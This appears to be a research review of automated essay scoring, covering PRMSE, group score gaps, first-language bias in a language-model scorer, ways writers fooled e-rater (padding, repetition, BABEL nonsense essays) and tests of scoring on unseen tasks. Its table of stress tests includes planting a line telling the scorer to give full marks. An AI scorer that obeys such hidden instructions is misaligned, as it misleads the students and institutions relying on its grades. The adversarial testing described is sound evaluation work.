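Comparing the engine with the agreement between two raters still makes the result depend on how good the raters are. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 raters of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. They compared one good system with pairs of raters from each quality group. Its correlation with a pair's average mark was about .69 when the raters were poor and .86 when they were good, although its scores never changed.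 The system's advantage over human agreement ranged from .05 to .30 and was largest with the worst raters. When the researchers ranked all 25 systems by this advantage, each against a different pair of raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones.

### PRMSE

Loukina and colleagues recommended a statistic that compares the machine with T instead of with anyone's actual marks. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

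PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between M and T) ÷ variance of T

A value of 1 means the machine predicts every true score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score.

Nobody can observe T, but essays with two human marks make it possible to estimate everything in the formula. Both marks on an essay share the same T, so any difference between them comes from the raters' errors. The calculation has three steps:

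- Error variance = average of (first mark − second mark)² ÷ 2
- Variance of T = variance of the human marks − error variance
- Average squared gap between M and T = average squared gap between M and H − error variance

In the earlier example, two imaginary readers differed by one point on 32 of 100 essays. Their marks have a variance of 0.65 and an average squared difference of 0.32. The error variance is half that difference, 0.16, which leaves 0.49 for the variance of T. If an engine's average squared gap from a single rater's marks is 0.25, its average squared gap from T is 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.49, or .82. Ignoring human error would give 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or .62. A single rater's marks, treated as predictions of T, have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.49, or .67.

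In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between .76 and .82 for the good system whichever raters the researchers used, while the uncorrected version ranged from .43 to .71. Loukina and colleagues advised estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 essays with two marks each, or perhaps 500 where raters correlate above .65. A PRMSE above 1, which is impossible in principle, is a sign that the sample is too small.

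The double-marked essays must also be a random sample. The second marks from the normal GRE procedure don't qualify, because a second person sees an essay only when e-rater and the first person disagree. Human errors are more common in those essays, so using them would make the raters look less reliable than they are. A programme that works this way has to send some essays to a second rater at random.

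PRMSE depends on how strongly the machine's scores correlate with T, how severe they are and how widely they spread. Adjusting their average and spread can raise PRMSE no higher than the square of the correlation. That limit is about .83 for the generic e-rater on the TOEFL essay in the table, and .70 for a single rater.

There is no agreed pass mark for PRMSE. To look for one, Casabianca and colleagues took a question from an English test for schoolchildren that a machine scored almost perfectly, made the machine scores worse step by step, and measured how pupils' total scores changed. The changes were noticeable below a PRMSE of .70, and they suggested .70 as a minimum unless there is other evidence for the scores. Between .70 and about .95, they thought the decision should also depend on how much the question counts and what is at stake. In the shortest version of their test, a PRMSE of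 around .90 still had more than a trivial effect, although the question carried only 8.7% of the points. Each essay carries about half the points on a two-essay writing test, so .70 would be a very lenient standard for an engine scoring alone.

### Differences between groups of writers

The criterion for groups caused ETS the most trouble. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater's average scores with human ones by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups the two averages were almost identical. The main exception was mainland China, whose candidates received much higher scores from e-rater than from human raters. On the GRE the gap was more than half a standard deviation, over five times the limit of .10. Taiwan and other Asian countries showed no such gap.

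The comparison with Taiwan makes it hard to attribute the gap to the Chinese language itself. *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) suggested that such gaps arise because e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes gave too little credit for content. One guess is that memorised all-purpose paragraphs contribute to the gap, since they add length but little content, and test preparation can differ between places that share a language.

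*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), a later study of the same problem, found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might decide, for example, that an essay whose errors obscure its meaning can't get more than a 3, however long and well organised it is. In a weighted sum, extra length can always make up for extra errors. The two methods would give similar marks to most essays but different marks to long ones with many errors, so a group that writes many such essays will show a gap between human and machine scores.

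ETS responded to the China result by using e-rater only to check human scores on the GRE, instead of averaging its score with a rater's. Ramineni and Williamson reported that this prevented any adverse effect on candidates' scores, but e-rater probably still has some influence. Suppose an essay from China deserves a 3 and e-rater, which tends to score that group too high, gives it a 4. If the rater also wrongly gives it a 4, the two scores agree and the mistake stands, whereas a mistaken 2 triggers a second reading. Mistakes in the candidate's favour therefore survive more often than mistakes against, which leaves the group a small advantage.

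### Which score is biased?

A gap between machine and human scores is different from a gap between groups, and neither is proof of bias. Suppose human raters give one group an average of 4.0 and another 3.5. If the engine gives the same averages, it passes the group criterion, but the second group still scores half a point lower. That might reflect a real difference in writing, or a prejudice that the engine learned from the raters. If the engine instead gives both groups an average of 4.0, it fails the criterion, because it scores the second group half a point higher than the raters did.

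That second case has at least three possible explanations. The engine may be rewarding something irrelevant, such as padding. The raters may be penalising something irrelevant, such as an unfamiliar style. Or both may be measuring relevant skills but weighing them differently, and which weighting is right depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Human scores can't show which explanation is right because they are one side of the disagreement. Adding raters from the same pool or calculating PRMSE doesn't help, since both rely on whatever preferences those raters share.

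Researchers could investigate further by correcting the grammar in a sample of essays, leaving the ideas unchanged, and measuring how much each scorer's marks change. They could also check, as the ETS criteria suggest, whether human or machine scores better predict an outside measure within each group. ETS cautiously relied on human marks for the GRE while the cause was unclear, but it did not establish that the raters were right.

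### First language in newer models

A July 2026 study raises the same problem with a language model. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, further trained on 480 TOEFL essays from two writing tasks. He tested it on 12,100 other TOEFL essays from eight different tasks, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so he converted the model's scores to the same bands.

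The model put 77.8% of the essays in the right band, with a QWK of .702, just over the ETS threshold. It did about equally well on all eight tasks. But within each band, it scored writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on its scale of 0 to 5, than speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, it put 52% of the European-language group's essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. In the high band, it agreed with the raters on 86% of German speakers' essays but only 52% of Japanese speakers'.

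Gayed showed that the pattern didn't follow the number of training essays from each language. Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers, but their scores moved in opposite directions. He left open whether the model is biased or the European writers really were better within each band. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, so two groups can both be "medium" and still differ by a large fraction of a point.

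The second explanation deserves weight because even a perfect scorer would produce some of this pattern. Human marks contain errors, and if most of a group's essays are in the high band, one in the medium band is more likely to be there because the raters marked it too low. A perfect scorer would put it higher, which would look like favouritism when compared with the human bands. Gayed's figures fit this quite well. The 11 languages rank in nearly the same order by share of high-band essays as by how generously the model scored them, with a rank correlation of about .96. This doesn't rule out bias in the model, since a bias towards the same groups would give the same order.

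Gayed said that resolving the question would require the raters' original scores or new human marks. Either would show whether the model departs from the raters. If it does, testers would have the same problem ETS had with mainland China, with two sets of scores and no neutral one. The direction would be different, though, because e-rater scored mainland Chinese candidates above the human raters, while Gayed's model scored Chinese speakers about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average for their band. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, but they are a good reason not to assume that one engine's group differences will also appear in another.

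Differences also appear when a language model scores essays from marking instructions alone. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that careful instructions brought language models close to the performance of a traditional engine. Both kinds of scorer differed from human raters on essays by English language learners. The gaps were larger overall for the traditional engine and subtler for the language models, so a check that detects the engine's gaps might miss those of the language models.

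## Nonsense essays that received high scores

Like e-rater, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade measured things that a computer can count. Page, who designed it in the 1960s, called the qualities that raters care about trins (from "intrinsic") and the countable features that go along with them proxes (from "approximate"). One trin was diction. A student with good diction probably uses rarer words, so a prox for diction can be the share of an essay's words that are missing from a list of common words.

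Page's program scored essays using 30 variables he called proxes, which stood in for the intrinsic qualities of writing, or trins. Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader*, a textbook chapter on the program's history, reports that the proxes together correlated at .71 with human marks on each of two sets of essays. They therefore accounted for about half the variance in the marks, though the program could not analyse what the essays meant. By 1995 Page was trying a newer version on essays from a teacher-licensing test. He told Education Week (1995) that the goal was to measure the trins, but that the proxes "do a good job".

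How well these measures work depends on the writers. Page's students presumably weren't thinking about lists of common words, but a student who knows how the program works can add uncommon words without improving her diction.

### Writers who set out to fool e-rater

ETS examined this danger several years before it used e-rater on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to write GRE essays that e-rater would score wrongly. Twenty-seven took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They read a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it searched for. For each writing task, the researchers asked them for one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers marked the resulting 63 essays without knowing which of the two each writer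 was attempting.

The tricks hardly affected the readers. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the two readers' marks correlated at .82, close to the .83 and .85 that ETS found for ordinary GRE essays in its study of prospective graduate students. E-rater's scores correlated with the two readers' marks at only .42 and .37. The machine's scores were within a point of a reader's mark on 65% of the essays, compared with 93% in the study of ordinary essays.

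Raising a score was much easier than lowering one. The writers expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 did, eight of them by two points or more. They expected 24 to score too low, and only 10 did, none by more than two points. Some of the overscoring might have happened with any weak essay, because that version of e-rater bunched its scores around the average, but that can't explain why some very poor essays got a 6.

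The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other essays rambled or used faulty logic but included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, summarised the study in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013). It noted that the writers of some essays that scored 6 had simply agreed with a passage they should have analysed. Essays that scored too low included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

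Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer on an important test. ETS then added filters that flag repetition and essays that share little vocabulary with the writing task. In the later trial on more than 750,000 GRE essays, the filters caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that raters had given a 0. They sent only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays to a second person. The filters work well on empty or irrelevant answers, but e-rater still cannot tell a sound argument from a confused one when both are on topic.

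### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman went further and generated essays with no meaning at all. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program he built in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, and finished it in four weekly meetings.

The user types one to three keywords. BABEL then builds sentences from stored grammatical patterns and fills them with randomly chosen words, many of them long and rare. The same pattern appears in an essay on education, which contains "Society will always authenticate curriculum", and in one on theatre, which contains "Humankind will always encompass money". A third essay contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The paragraphs have plausible linking phrases, the spelling is correct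 and most of the grammar is sound, but the text means nothing.

Perelman's group got high scores for nonsense essays from all four engines they could get access to: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online-course provider edX. Pearson had refused to let Perelman use its engine in 2012, when a company vice president objected that he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

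The group got access to e-rater by paying for ETS's online GRE practice test. BABEL normally generated about 500 words, but e-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman made longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two texts generated from the same keywords. He submitted 19 pairs, each with an issue essay and an argument essay. Scores ranged from 4 on both essays in a pair to 6 on both. Of the 38 essays, 16 got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

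He didn't give the lengths of the other 22, so these figures can't show how much the extra words added. E-rater's design suggests they helped. Perelman reports that the engine measured organisation by the number of sections it found in an essay, and development by their average length. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the whole essay, so an engine that gives credit for both also gives credit for length.

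These results don't show that a candidate could have got a 6 on the real GRE with a BABEL essay, because a person also reads every GRE essay. ETS's 2014 account describes e-rater's score as only a check, while a 2020 ETS web page quoted by Perelman says the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when they closely agree. Under either rule, if the reader gave the essay a 1 and e-rater gave it a 6, the essay would go to a second reader. BABEL is therefore much weaker evidence about the accuracy of GRE results than about what e-rater measures.

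### ETS's filter

ETS responded by developing a filter for BABEL essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 of these essays for 100 writing tasks from three examinations. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none of its existing filters flagged them. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave many of the essays a 3 on three of the five types of task. The scores hardly changed on the fourth type and didn't change at all on the fifth, which asked for a summary of two sources.

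The researchers then compared BABEL essays with real ones that had similar e-rater scores. Every BABEL essay used rarer words than any of the real ones. This helps explain the high scores, because e-rater had learned from real essays that rarer words go with better marks. Its formula is a weighted sum with no check for implausible values, so an essay gets more credit for rarer words even when they are much rarer than any student uses.

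The same oddity makes BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on e-rater's features. In a test set of 41,260 essays, it identified every BABEL essay and flagged no real ones. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from actual examinations, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Raters had given all but one of those a 1 or judged them impossible to score. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 76, which is the figure for the summary task alone.) In live testing, a flagged essay would go to a person.

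Perelman objected that the filter is unnecessary, since no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. Candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he thought the filter would almost certainly miss that. He is probably right, because the classifier works by detecting BABEL's extreme vocabulary, and a student who has learned thirty impressive words will still write much like other students. Cahill and colleagues themselves said that text mixing some nonsense with reasonable sentences would be harder to detect.

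But if no candidate can produce such text, BABEL's high scores are weak evidence of how often real candidates get away with something similar. Some evidence suggests that milder tricks work less well. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman fairly replied that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but ten well-placed words may be about as many as a coached student could manage.

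The most realistic danger may be memorised paragraphs like those suspected in the mainland China scores, which the BABEL filter isn't designed to catch.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists, and averages the similarity of all pairs of words in the essay. BABEL essays scored lower on this measure, on average, than real ones for every type of task. The two groups' scores overlapped most on the summary task, where e-rater's scores for BABEL essays hadn't fallen. This measure comes closer than the filter to fixing the problem, because it is meant to add something that was missing from the score itself. But it can't show whether an essay makes an argument, since shuffling all the words in a good essay would leave the average the same.

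### How close agreement can hide the fault

An engine can agree closely with human raters and still give nonsense essays high scores, even if the developer makes no statistical mistake. In a timed examination, students who argue well and know many words usually also write more. Raters give them high marks for the argument. When a developer fits an engine to those marks, the regression gives length and rare words positive weights because both predict the marks. The engine may have no measure of the argument and still predict the marks on these essays well.

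The developer then tests the engine on a held-out sample. Those essays come from the same kind of students under the same conditions, so the long ones are again mostly the good ones, and agreement is high again. A larger sample doesn't help, because length and quality are correlated there too. The correlation weakens when students write to raise their scores, for example by padding their essays with words that add no reasons, which the engine still rewards. Because the score leaves out the argument (Messick's construct under-representation), students can raise it without writing any better (irrelevant easiness).

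Perelman compares proxes to the books in a house. A visitor who sees three walls of books can reasonably guess that the owner is well read, but an interior decorator may have bought them by the foot.

ETS's own data show how strongly length and score are linked in ordinary essays. E-rater used to reject essays over 800 words. Wendler and Bridgeman report that most of the rejected GRE essays had between 800 and 1,000 words, and that 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays in that range had received a 6. ETS therefore raised the limit to 1,000 words. The change was sensible for candidates who wrote long essays in good faith, but it also allowed e-rater to score Perelman's 950-word nonsense.

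Length can also lead engines to score short texts too low. Perelman cites a report by Mark Shermis, who led the 2012 Hewlett comparison, that several early engines gave the Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. The speech is about 270 words long. It doesn't answer a school writing task, so a low score could be reasonable, but an engine that gave low scores to every short text would produce the same result.

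Teaching to the score is older than machine scoring. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The readers saw what had happened, but an engine that counts linking words would have given the papers credit for them.

### Tests that separate quality from its stand-ins

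Because ordinary essays hide the fault, testers need essays in which length and quality come apart. One way to get them is to alter real essays. For a test of argument writing, useful changes include these:

| Change to a real essay | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | Fall, because the reasons no longer connect |
| Repeat two paragraphs | Stay the same or fall |
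| Swap common words for rarer synonyms | Stay about the same, or fall if the new words don't fit |
| Replace the reasons with irrelevant facts of equal length | Fall sharply |
| Cut repetition but keep every point | Stay the same or rise |
| Add a line telling the scorer to give full marks | Not rise |

Human readers also have to mark the altered essays, because nobody knows in advance how far a score should fall. Suppose shuffling lowers the readers' average from 4.2 to 2.5 and the engine's from 4.2 to 4.1. The engine has then detected almost none of what the readers objected to. The last change in the table matters mainly for language models, which may follow an instruction hidden in an essay.

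Cahill and colleagues describe a study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source engines for marking short answers by artificially lengthening the answers or adding words from the question or general academic words. The effect varied greatly from engine to engine, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could predict it from an engine's design alone. Testers therefore need to measure the effect on each engine.

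Testers could also collect unaltered essays of 380 to 420 words that readers marked anywhere from 2 to 6, and check whether the engine ranks them in the same order. Agreement may drop in such a narrow sample, even between human readers, so a second reader should mark the essays too.

Partial correlation does something similar with the whole sample. It estimates how closely machine and human scores would agree among essays of the same length:

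partial correlation = (r(H,M) − r(H,L) × r(M,L)) ÷ √[(1 − r(H,L)²) × (1 − r(M,L)²)]

Suppose two engines' scores both correlate at .72 with a reader's marks, enough to pass ETS's .70 rule. The reader's marks correlate with essay length at .70, engine A's scores at .95 and engine B's at .60. The partial correlation with the reader, which controls for length, is .25 for engine A and .53 for engine B. If a second reader's marks correlate with the first's at .75 and with length at .70, the partial correlation between the two readers is .51. So after allowing for length, engine B does as well as a second reader, while engine A adds little to a word count.

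This calculation removes too much if essays are longer partly because they give more reasons and evidence, which readers are right to reward, so the figure for two readers is a better benchmark than any fixed minimum. The method also assumes straight-line relationships and can only adjust for stand-ins that the tester has measured.

Expert review can find other nonsense essays that received high scores. Experienced readers take essays on which the machine and human scores differ by two points or more, and decide which score is better and why, without knowing which came from the machine. They should also read some essays on which the scores agree, since the machine and a tired reader may both have given credit for padding.

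### Language models and essays written by AI

A language model scorer doesn't rely on a fixed sum of counted features, and its score can depend on what the words mean together. A current model is therefore unlikely to give a BABEL essay a high score. It is harder to establish whether the model gives meaning the right weight when it scores an essay that makes sense.

*Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) tests whether scorers respond to what an essay argues for. The researchers had language models write essays for 50 writing tasks on sensitive subjects from IELTS, an English proficiency test. They sorted the essays into 100 that only argued a case and 190 harmful ones, which promoted discrimination, hatred or immoral conduct.

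GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognised only 46% of the harmful essays when asked to tell the two kinds apart. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model from Meta, recognised 74%. Kim and colleagues then marked the same texts with four neural scoring engines that they had trained on real IELTS essays. All four gave the harmful essays a higher average than the others, by 0.04 to 0.51 points on a six-point scale. Four small language models, given no rubric, scored the harmful essays 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the others.

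Adding a rubric to the marking instructions raised the language models' agreement with human marks on real essays from a QWK of about .62 to about .80. It also raised the scores that three of the four models gave harmful essays, by more than a point in one case. But scores for the other essays rose too, and the gap narrowed for only two models. Telling the models to mark down harmful content lowered the harmful essays' scores by between half a point and just over a point, while agreement on real essays improved slightly.

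Kim and colleagues treat a high score for a harmful essay as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a test measures command of English, a fluent and well-organised defence of a repugnant view might deserve a high mark, and the study had no human scores for the harmful essays to settle the question. The comparison is also imperfect because the Mistral model wrote most of the essays, while nearly everything the Qwen model wrote was merely argumentative, so the engines may partly have been responding to differences in style. Still, the language models' scores changed with the instructions about content, and scores based only on a fixed set of surface features can't change in this way.

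The engines in that study scored text that no student had written, and schools increasingly receive such text too. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024) had human raters and e-rater score GRE essays by ten language models. The best two, Gemini and GPT-4o, which are now two years old, averaged 4.78 and 4.67 out of 6, between the GRE's descriptions of a competent essay and a generally thoughtful one. In its account of the research, ETS reported important differences between AI and human essays and said the challenge mattered most for unsupervised writing.

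Essays written by language models are in one way a harder case than BABEL's, because they make sense. A language model easily produces clean grammar, a wide vocabulary and orderly paragraphs, so these features are little evidence of how good its argument is. But a scoring engine trained on students' essays has learned to treat them as signs of a strong writer. Even an accurate score for the text would not measure the ability of the student who handed it in.

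Defenders of modern scoring can point out that filters catch the crudest tricks, people still read essays on examinations such as the GRE, and language models can respond to content. Critics can reply that developers still judge most systems by their agreement with human scores on ordinary essays, a check that failed to reveal the problem before. The critics have the better case on what developers need to show, but neither side has much direct evidence on whether current language models still give nonsense high scores. Kim and colleagues' scoring tests used only models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading ones, and their essays were offensive rather than badly reasoned. A more direct test would repeat *Stumping E-Rater* with today's scorers and let the writers use language models too. In 2014 it took four people to build a program that could write high-scoring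 essays, but a student can now ask one chatbot to revise an essay until another gives it a 6.

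## Scoring text types the system has not seen

A scoring engine is normally trained on hundreds of marked essays written for the task it will score. Marking that many essays is practical for an examination that reuses its tasks for years, but many schools and testing programmes set a new task every time. If an engine trained on old tasks could score a new one, nobody would have to mark a batch of essays by hand first. Researchers have used the public essays from the Hewlett competition, usually called the ASAP essays, to test how well this works.

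### Training on seven tasks and testing on the eighth

The researchers set aside every essay on one of the eight tasks, train the engine on the other seven, and compare its scores on the missing task with the readers' marks. They repeat this for each task. In an ordinary held-out test, the test essays answer the same tasks as the training essays, so the engine can rely on patterns specific to those tasks. For example, it can learn that answers about airships score better if they mention flammable gas, which would not help it score a story about laughter.

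Most methods look for signs of quality that mean the same thing on every task. A 2020 system called PAES replaces words with their parts of speech, so that its scores don't depend on the vocabulary of a particular topic, and adds general measures such as length and readability. Later systems try to make the network represent essays on different tasks in similar ways. In *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train one part of the program to guess whether an essay comes from an old task or the new one, while another part adjusts how the essay is represented until the first can no longer tell. The features that remain should be common to all tasks, such as grammar and coherence.

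Features common to all tasks don't capture whether an essay answers the question, because that depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a component that gives unmarked essays on the new task provisional scores, based on similar essays, and learns from those scores. This suits an examination board, which has thousands of unmarked essays after an exam, but not a teacher who wants feedback on the first essay handed in.

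The newest approach uses language models without asking them for a score. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran each essay through several models, recorded the numbers the models computed internally, and fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that turns those numbers into a mark. Averaged over the eight unseen tasks, the best probe reached a QWK of .709 for the overall mark. The best earlier system in their comparison, from 2025, reached .679, and PAES reached .657. But Chi and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of a model's many internal components (1,024 in one model) and reported the one that did best on the test essays. They acknowledged that this rules out any claim to have beaten the earlier systems. The .709 is therefore optimistic. The earlier systems had gained about .02 in the five years since PAES.

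Engines that train on the target task do better than those that don't. According to *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), BERT, a network already trained on general text, reached an agreement of .803 with the reference score on task 1, against .721 between the two readers. The reference score combines both readers' marks, which favours the machine. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2024) ran both kinds of system on all eight tasks. The table shows their results on the overall mark for a 2020 system that trained on the target task and for PMAES, a 2023 system that didn't.

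| Task | Text type | Trained on this task | Not trained on it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | .793 | .775 | .018 |
| 2 | Argument | .646 | .568 | .078 |
| 3 | Question on a passage | .690 | .540 | .150 |
| 4 | Question on a passage | .818 | .573 | .245 |
| 5 | Question on a passage | .800 | .694 | .106 |
| 6 | Question on a passage | .812 | .559 | .253 |
| 7 | Story | .758 | .667 | .091 |
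| 8 | Story | .641 | .418 | .223 |
| Average | | .745 | .599 | .146 |

The two systems differ in design, so the loss isn't due only to the unseen task. Chi and colleagues also report a higher average for PMAES, .671, perhaps partly because Li and Ng held out one more task for tuning, which left six for training. An unseen task probably lowers agreement by .07 to .15, enough to take a typical engine from above the common minimum of .70 to below it.

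Training on several tasks together does little harm as long as the target task is among them. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a single model trained on all eight tasks lost no more than .005 in QWK compared with a separate model for each. One network can evidently learn eight different scoring standards, but it is less accurate on a task whose standard it has not seen in training.

### A new topic or a new kind of writing?

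Li and Ng call the experiment "a rather strange setup". The eight tasks mix three text types, and their rubrics differ. An engine marking the stories in task 7 has trained on 11,409 essays from the other seven tasks, of which only the 723 from task 8, or 6%, are stories. If it does badly, the cause may be the new topic, the new rubric, or the shortage of stories in its training data. Li and Ng doubt that the experiment makes sense when the training and test essays are of different types.

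Their objection is sound, but it doesn't fully fit the results. Answers about a passage lose the most in the table, .19 on average, compared with .16 for the stories and .05 for the arguments, even though three of the seven training tasks are of the same type. If a shortage of similar training essays were the main problem, these answers should lose the least. They again lost the most when Li and Ng also trained the systems on marks for separate qualities, such as organisation. A likely reason is that readers marked these answers on what they said about the passage, and what makes a good answer about airships has little to do with what makes a good answer about a cyclist, even though both tasks are of the same type.

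Training on one story task doesn't much help the system score the other either, and may even hinder it. When Chi and colleagues removed task 7 from the training essays and retested the system on the other tasks, agreement on task 8, the only other story task, rose by about 6% averaged over all the marks. Most of the gain was in the marks for content and language conventions, and agreement on the overall mark hardly changed.

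The stories in task 7 come from seventh graders and average 168 words, while those in task 8 come from tenth graders and average 605. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) uses these differences, and the wider scale of task 8, to explain why a language model scorer with no training on either task did better on task 8. Two tasks are too few to show whether the features they share are common to stories in general.

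### What ICLE++ offers instead

Li and Ng built ICLE++, a collection of 1,006 essays by university students learning English as a foreign language. The essays are all persuasive and cover ten topics, such as whether prisons are outdated or whether television is the opium of the masses. Two trained annotators marked each essay from 1 to 4 in half points, for overall quality and for ten separate qualities, and settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, the QWK between their overall marks was .805.

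An engine can train on some ICLE++ topics and be tested on another while the text type, the rubric and the kind of writer stay the same. Most of the essays are between 500 and 600 words long, so length is a weak clue to the mark. The number of different words correlates with the overall mark at .69 in the ASAP essays but at .10 in ICLE++, where the best of the 86 surface features that Li and Ng tried, a readability index, reaches only .31.

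The engines did badly. Among those trained on the target topic, the best reached an average QWK of .40 and the others were between .28 and .34. PMAES, which was not trained on the target topic, reached .25, or .28 with extra training on the separate qualities. Li and Ng observe that the results with and without the target topic are similar. This is weak evidence that a change of topic does little harm when the text type stays the same, because an engine with a QWK of .28 has learned so little that a new topic can't lower its QWK much.

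The low scores probably have several causes. The engines had far fewer essays to learn from than in ASAP, with as few as 39 on one topic. About 90% of the essays also have an overall mark of 2.5, 3 or 3.5, and a narrow spread lowers QWK. The spread can't be the whole explanation, because the two annotators reached a QWK of .805 on the same essays. The engines also date from 2020 to 2023, so the results don't show how a current language model would perform. They do suggest that much of the older engines' success on ASAP came from essay length and features that correlate with it, the same weakness that the BABEL essays exposed.

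### Four kinds of change

"Unseen" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| What changes | What should stay the same | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Text type, rubric and kind of writer | Train on several argument tasks and test on another one |
| Text type | Kind of writer and, as far as possible, the rubric | Train on arguments and test on stories; compare with an engine that trained on equally many stories about other topics |
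| Rubric | Essays and writers | Mark the same essays under a new rubric, and keep those marks out of training |
| Population | Task and rubric | Give the same task to other writers, such as older students or learners of English |

The comparison in the text-type row is the only one that can't be made with ASAP. Suppose three engines mark the same new set of stories. The first trained on stories about that topic and gets a QWK of .76. The second trained on stories about other topics and gets .70, and the third trained only on arguments and gets .52. The new topic then lowers QWK by .06, and the new text type lowers it by a further .18. Without the second engine, a researcher would see only the total drop of .24 and couldn't tell how much came from the topic and how much from the text type.

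The TOEFL study by Gayed, described earlier, tests almost only the effect of topic, because the eight test tasks were new to the model but were all of one type and from one examination. Its steady results across those tasks are good evidence about new TOEFL topics, but they don't show how well the model would score emails or stories. In practice, several things often change at once. For example, when an engine used at one university is introduced at another, the assignments, criteria and students are usually all new.

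### New rubrics for old essays

A teacher may keep the same assignment but start marking it for something else. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could adapt to such a change, using 500 argument essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. People had marked every essay from 0 to 4 under six critical-thinking rubrics, grouped in three pairs, which covered skills such as dealing with counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1, a small language model, on the marks for two pairs, then gave it the text of the other two rubrics and had it mark 100 test essays under them.

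They repeated this for each pair under several training conditions. Krippendorff's alpha, like QWK, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Scorer | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 37.2% | .251 |
| Llama, trained on other essays under other rubrics | 39.9% | .346 |
| The same, also trained to rate six general qualities | 43.6% | .363 |
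| Llama, whose training included the test essays' marks under the other rubrics | 47.0% | .412 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 53.2% | .476 |

The six general qualities include how clearly the essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. Rating them first seems to have helped the model apply an unfamiliar rubric, though the benefit was small once the model had seen human marks for the test essays.

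Those marks helped more than anything else, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that they gave the model a better general representation of each essay. That may be a problem, because a model that has learned that an essay got high marks for its evidence can predict a high mark for its counterarguments without checking for any. This is the halo effect again, and it would raise agreement wherever the six marks tend to be high or low together. Testers can detect it by looking at essays with uneven marks, such as those with good evidence and no opposing view.

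GPT-5, which had no training on any of the marks, did best on every measure. It dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. But GPT-5 matched the human mark only about half the time, and its alpha of .476 would be a poor basis for grading. How much of the shortfall is due to the model depends on how well two people agree under the same rubrics. They may not agree very well on something like logical fallacies in a twelve-year-old's essay.

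### Why each task needs its own result

Kumar and colleagues pooled the predictions for all six rubrics before calculating agreement. This common practice can be badly misleading when tasks or rubrics have different average marks.

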